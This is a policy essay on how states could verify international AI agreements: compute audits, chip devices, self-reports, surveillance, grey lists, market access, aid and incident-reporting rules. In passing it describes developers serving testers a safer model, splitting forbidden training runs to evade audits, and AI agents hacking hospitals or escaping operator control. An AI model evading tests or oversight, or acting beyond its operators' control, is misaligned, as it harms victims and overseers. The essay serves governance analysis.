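A chip's location does not show what it is computing. One way to find out is to limit how chips communicate. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, but a chip that answers written questions sends out only a little text. Inspectors could therefore let chips exchange data freely within groups of, for example, 128, but restrict each group's connections to everything else. They could check this by inspecting the cables and network equipment, without reading any code. The limits might block legitimate work with images and video, and would become less useful if developers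 found ways to train with less communication.

Another method resembles a financial audit. The operator keeps a record of every job its chips run, and inspectors repeat parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the record is probably accurate. Inspectors then add up the chip time used by the verified jobs to see how much remains unexplained.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 6.9 million of them, 300,000 are left over. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, that is enough for about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. This is less than half the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but an operator who hid the same amount each month for three months could exceed the limit. Inspectors would therefore have to keep a running total of unverified time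 from month to month.

No trusted computers of this kind existed when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Governments would also have to let inspectors' machines handle code and model weights that they might guard as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that could back one another up. The RAND working paper is based on published research and 18 expert interviews.

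| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs and data the chips used | Basic versions were common, but versions that could resist a state needed more work |
| Taps on connections between chips | Whether the data exchanged fits the declared job | Needed design and testing |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared jobs explain all the chip use | Needed sensors, trusted computers and tests against cheating |
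| Whistleblower programmes | Concealed projects and false records | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Already in use |

Combining methods raises p, the chance of being caught. If three methods each had an independent 0.3 chance of exposing a violation, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. But Baker and colleagues note that a cheat will choose the activity least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 20 per cent of those in hidden ones, a cheat would build a hidden one, and p would be 0.2. Power meters would not raise p in that case, because the hidden data centre would not have any.

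### Which AI risks these checks could reach

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. If governments overcame the technical problems, they could use these methods to verify a limit on large training runs or a rule that developers must test a model before releasing it widely. The draft treaty goes much further, requiring monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. The RAND paper does not show that states could reliably verify a limit that low.

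Even a limit on large training runs would miss some risks. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could spread a forbidden run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. Developers can also make an existing model more capable without another large run, by training it further or giving it more computing time for each task. And a group of AI agents that hacks a foreign hospital may use too few chips to show up in an audit of large-scale computing.

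Verified facts about a model may not show that it is safe. Inspectors might prove that a company ran the agreed tests on the right model, but the tests might miss a danger.

### Standard self-reports

Self-reports under the ozone treaty are useful because every country uses the same unit and others can compare the figures with their own trade records. AI hardware meets both conditions fairly well. Governments could report numbers of chips, chip-hours and the computing operations used in large training runs. If a manufacturer recorded 10,000 chips sold to a country whose register showed only 9,200, inspectors could ask about the other 800. But trade records would not show chips that a country made and used at home, just as customs data did not show China's illegal CFC-11.

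A model's danger has no agreed unit, which is one reason companies' reports under the Hiroshima framework are so hard to compare.

Governments should therefore adopt standard reports for chips and large training runs, but mainly as a starting point for other checks. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) drew a similar lesson from five arms control and export control arrangements. They thought the Soviet germ weapons programme showed the danger of relying too heavily on self-reports in a treaty.

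### Equipment rules

Ballast tanks reduced oil pollution because they worked without the captain's cooperation, and because shipyards, insurers and ports could refuse a tanker that lacked them. Chip factories could provide the same kind of control over AI by fitting every new chip with a device that limits or records its use. Developers would then find it hard to buy new chips without the device.

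The device would also have to resist tampering, or owners could bypass it as some ships' engineers bypass their oil separators. Scher and Thiergart describe a design that puts a second, secure processor beside the AI chip, in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. They estimated that developing this would take one to two years, and that mass-producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take about another year. Both governments would have to trust that nobody had hidden a back door in it, and China has reason to distrust a device from an American chip company.

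The speed of AI development helps equipment rules in one way, because chip makers can replace much of the world's AI computing power within a few years, while a tanker without the right equipment might have sailed for thirty. Equipment rules are probably the best long-term option for limiting large training runs, but governments cannot rely on them until someone has built the devices and skilled attackers have tried to defeat them.

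### Outside detection

Scientists could detect CFC-11 from China without its permission because the gas had drifted beyond its borders. Training a model releases nothing comparable. A data centre training a model uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so do other data centres and some factories.

Outsiders can test models that companies offer to the public. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss models that a government or company uses only in secret. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers and give them a safer version.

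People inside a project are better placed to detect violations. A secret project large enough to train an advanced model would need many engineers, and any of them might talk. A whistleblower programme's success would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were. The threat of prison could keep most of them quiet. A reward like the $1 million that an American court gave a ship's engineer is worth little to someone who cannot safely leave the country.

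Outsiders can detect violations more easily once AI agents act on other people's computers. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network may leave records there that its operator cannot erase. Security companies and researchers could collect such evidence from many victims and publish it, as the Landmine Monitor does for mines. They would still have to show whose agent it was, which can be difficult if it connected through rented servers in a third country. Outside detection therefore works much better for rules about how AI systems behave than for rules about building them, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's advice.

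### Rivals' own surveillance

During the Cold War, each superpower could count the other's missile silos from space and had promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined how common such arrangements are, using a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. All 10 clauses that protect national technical means, such as satellites, were in bilateral treaties, as were all 7 bans on concealment.

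They infer that a multilateral treaty protecting such surveillance of AI would be new. It would be less new than the count suggests, because the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1996 nuclear test ban are both multilateral and forbid interference with national technical means. The database may classify these clauses differently. Even so, the general pattern makes sense, because few countries outside the two superpowers had much surveillance to protect.

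AI only partly meets the conditions that made this surveillance work. Satellites can spot a large data centre under construction but will probably not show whether it will hold AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think intelligence agencies might reliably find secret sites with more than 50,000 chips, but would be much less likely to find smaller ones. Agencies could learn more by breaking into a data centre's network, but the operator could not tell the intrusion from the start of an attack. A state could therefore hardly promise to leave its computers open to surveillance in the way it can promise not to cover its missile silos.

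Surveillance could therefore help the United States and China watch each other's largest sites, but most other countries would need an institution to watch for them. In the Uppsala data, bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with many parties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often.

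Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI inspectorate on this model that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection. They want automatic triggers because governments have been reluctant to request an inspection of a state with a powerful ally. This is sensible, though a trigger set too low would send inspectors to many compliant sites. Staffing would also be difficult, since international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The data cover only which methods states chose, not which ones caught cheats.

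### Loss of market access and the grey list

The ozone treaty threatened non-members with the loss of trade in particular chemicals. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering, can restrict a country's access to markets through a public warning, without a trade ban.

FATF members and their regional partners assess one another against 40 recommendations. A team of officials from other countries studies the reviewed country's laws, then visits to interview police, regulators and banks. The wider membership debates the team's draft and settles the ratings. A country with serious weaknesses normally has about a year to improve. If it does too little, the FATF can put it on the "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix their problems under closer monitoring. A "black list" covers countries that do not cooperate.

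The grey list forbids no transactions, but it seems to cost countries a lot of money. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), written for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, according to Mwanaspoti's *What Kenya stands to lose*. BusinessNow.mt reports the paper's estimates as a fall of 3 per cent of GDP in direct investment inflows and 2.9 per cent in inflows into shares and bonds.

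Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller effect. They estimate that inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and that only 40 to 70 per cent of the effect reverses when a country leaves the list. Their figure may be lower partly because they set out to measure only the effect of the listing itself, not what banks had already done during the assessment.

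Both estimates face the selection problem. The FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and investors might have withdrawn anyway. Some earlier studies found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui try to address this problem by comparing flows just before and just after each announcement, and find a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the listing date. This makes it more likely that the listing itself caused the drop, but it does not show that listing reduces money laundering.

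Banks act on the list to protect themselves. A bank that moves criminal money can face heavy fines at home, and every payment from a listed country may need extra checks. If business with that country brings in $1 million a year and the checks cost $1.2 million, the bank will drop it even if it thinks most customers are honest. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement. In the compliance condition, it raises L, the loss from being caught, without a vote on sanctions.

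Governments could list countries that fail to supervise their AI companies. A list alone would not be enough, because a cloud company loses nothing today by serving a customer in one of those countries. The cloud company's own regulator would also have to make it check such customers more carefully, or hold it responsible for what they did.

### Who controls chips and cloud services

States outside the leading group need advanced chips and large cloud services, so the threat of losing them could encourage compliance. A cloud company can see roughly how much computing power a customer uses and can cut that customer off within hours, which makes cloud access the better tool for a quick and reversible penalty. A chip company cannot easily take back chips it has sold, but it can refuse to sell the next generation. Chip sales are therefore better suited to slow pressure on a country that wants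 its own data centres.

The United States holds most of this control. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell more than half of the world's cloud computing. Firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands supply essential parts of the chip industry, but the United States has persuaded or compelled many of them to follow its export rules. No other state could credibly threaten to cut the United States off from its own companies, so the penalty would fall on every country except the one with the most advanced models. The grey list has a similar problem, since Lagarda and Verastegui found its effects mainly in emerging and developing economies.

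The United States also restricts chips for reasons that have nothing to do with compliance. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen summit, treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. If those chips are worth 10 to China but the United States withholds them whether or not China keeps an agreement, the threat of losing them adds nothing to L. The threat would deter cheating only if China could gain or keep some access by complying, as a state outside the ozone treaty can keep trading by meeting the treaty's limits.

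China can retaliate too. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China cut supplies of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need, in response to American tariffs. Restricting market access could therefore work well as a penalty against smaller states, particularly if several governments judged compliance together. Between the United States and China, it would require a bargain over chips that neither has offered.

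### Aid

The Multilateral Fund worked because many countries wanted to stop using CFCs but could not afford to, and because it could withhold the next payment. Some states are in a similar position with AI. A government without specialists to test models or investigate incidents may need money and training before it can comply.

Aid can also persuade states to join. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help members use the technology peacefully. An AI agreement could offer safe models or time on foreign data centres, and withdraw them if a state broke the rules. This would lower g, the gain from cheating, for a state that wanted its own advanced AI mainly because it feared dependence on others.

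Aid would give the United States and China little reason to comply, since both can already afford to. Sharing technology would be a stronger incentive for China, but in September Trump said of the American lead, "I'm not looking to open it up." Aid is therefore a good way to bring more countries into an agreement, but it would do little to restrain the leading developers. Donors would also have to make sure that their help with AI did not build the capabilities that the agreement limits.

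### Incident notification

Governments report accidents more readily when others would probably find out anyway and when a prompt report does not bring punishment. When an AI agent enters a foreign computer, the first condition can hold because the victim may have evidence. The second does not yet hold, but governments could change that by agreement, without inventing new hardware, so notification is the feature they could improve soonest.

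The US–China incident channel, which at present obliges neither side to report anything, could have five new rules.

1. **A defined trigger.** Each government reports any case in which an AI system that it or a company on its territory operates enters, alters or disables a computer system in the other country without permission. Damage is not required. It also reports any agent that has escaped its operator's control and may still be running.
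2. **A time limit.** A company tells its own government within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the government tells the other within another 48. The first report needs to state only when the incident happened, which system it affected and whether the agent has stopped.
3. **Third-party reports.** Either government may submit evidence from security companies, researchers or other countries, and the other must investigate it.
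4. **A right to ask questions.** A government that receives a question answers within 24 hours. It hands over records of what the agent did on the other country's systems but keeps the model and its training data secret.
5. **Protection for prompt reporters.** Neither government imposes sanctions, brings charges or publicises the incident because of an accident that the other reported in time. A deliberate attack gets no protection, and nor does a late report.

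Pilots in the United States already have this kind of protection. If they report an unintentional breach of aviation rules to a NASA reporting system within ten days, they can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence.

The table shows what each rule does, using the example of a government that has just learned of such an incident. Reporting it would bring embarrassment and retaliation, a loss of 6 points, so the government gains 6 by staying silent. All the numbers are invented, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

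| Rule added | Term it moves | g | p | L | p × L | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | Silence |
| Defined trigger | L | 6 | 0.3 | 7 | 2.1 | Silence |
| Time limit | L | 6 | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 | Silence |
| Third-party reports | p | 6 | 0.45 | 10 | 4.5 | Silence |
| Right to ask questions | p | 6 | 0.55 | 10 | 5.5 | Silence |
| Protection | g | 3 | 0.55 | 10 | 5.5 | Report |

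The trigger raises L because a government that is caught can no longer claim that the incident didn't count. It is also easier to settle whether an agent had permission to enter a system than whether it caused "serious" harm. The time limit removes the excuse that officials were still investigating the incident. Outside evidence and questions make discovery more likely, and a false answer would be a second breach.

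Protection changes the result in this example, but it would not be enough alone. Adding only that rule to the present channel would make g 3 and the expected loss 1.2, so a government would still do better by staying silent. L would stay at 10, because a government that hides an incident isn't protected. By contrast, fewer travel bans after an outbreak would also reduce what a government loses when others discover one it has hidden.

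The low threshold could produce a very large number of reports, since agents visit huge numbers of websites and some will access systems they shouldn't. The governments might report minor cases in a monthly list and keep the 72-hour limit for official, medical and infrastructure systems.

Each government would also have to believe that the rules did not help the other catch up or stay ahead. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, the former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, and that this rivalry makes talks on cooperation harder. Limiting the records to what the agent did on the victim's machines would reduce the risk of helping the other side, but a skilled analyst could still learn something about a new model from how it broke in.

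The revised channel would still miss an intrusion that nobody noticed, because the reporting period starts only when a company discovers it. A government could disguise a deliberate attack as an accident and report it promptly to claim protection, and the agent's records might not show what its operators had intended. If a laboratory trained a dangerous model that never accessed a Chinese or American system from outside, neither government would have to report it. The two governments also would not have to tell Australia about an agent in an Australian health portal unless they opened the channel to other countries.
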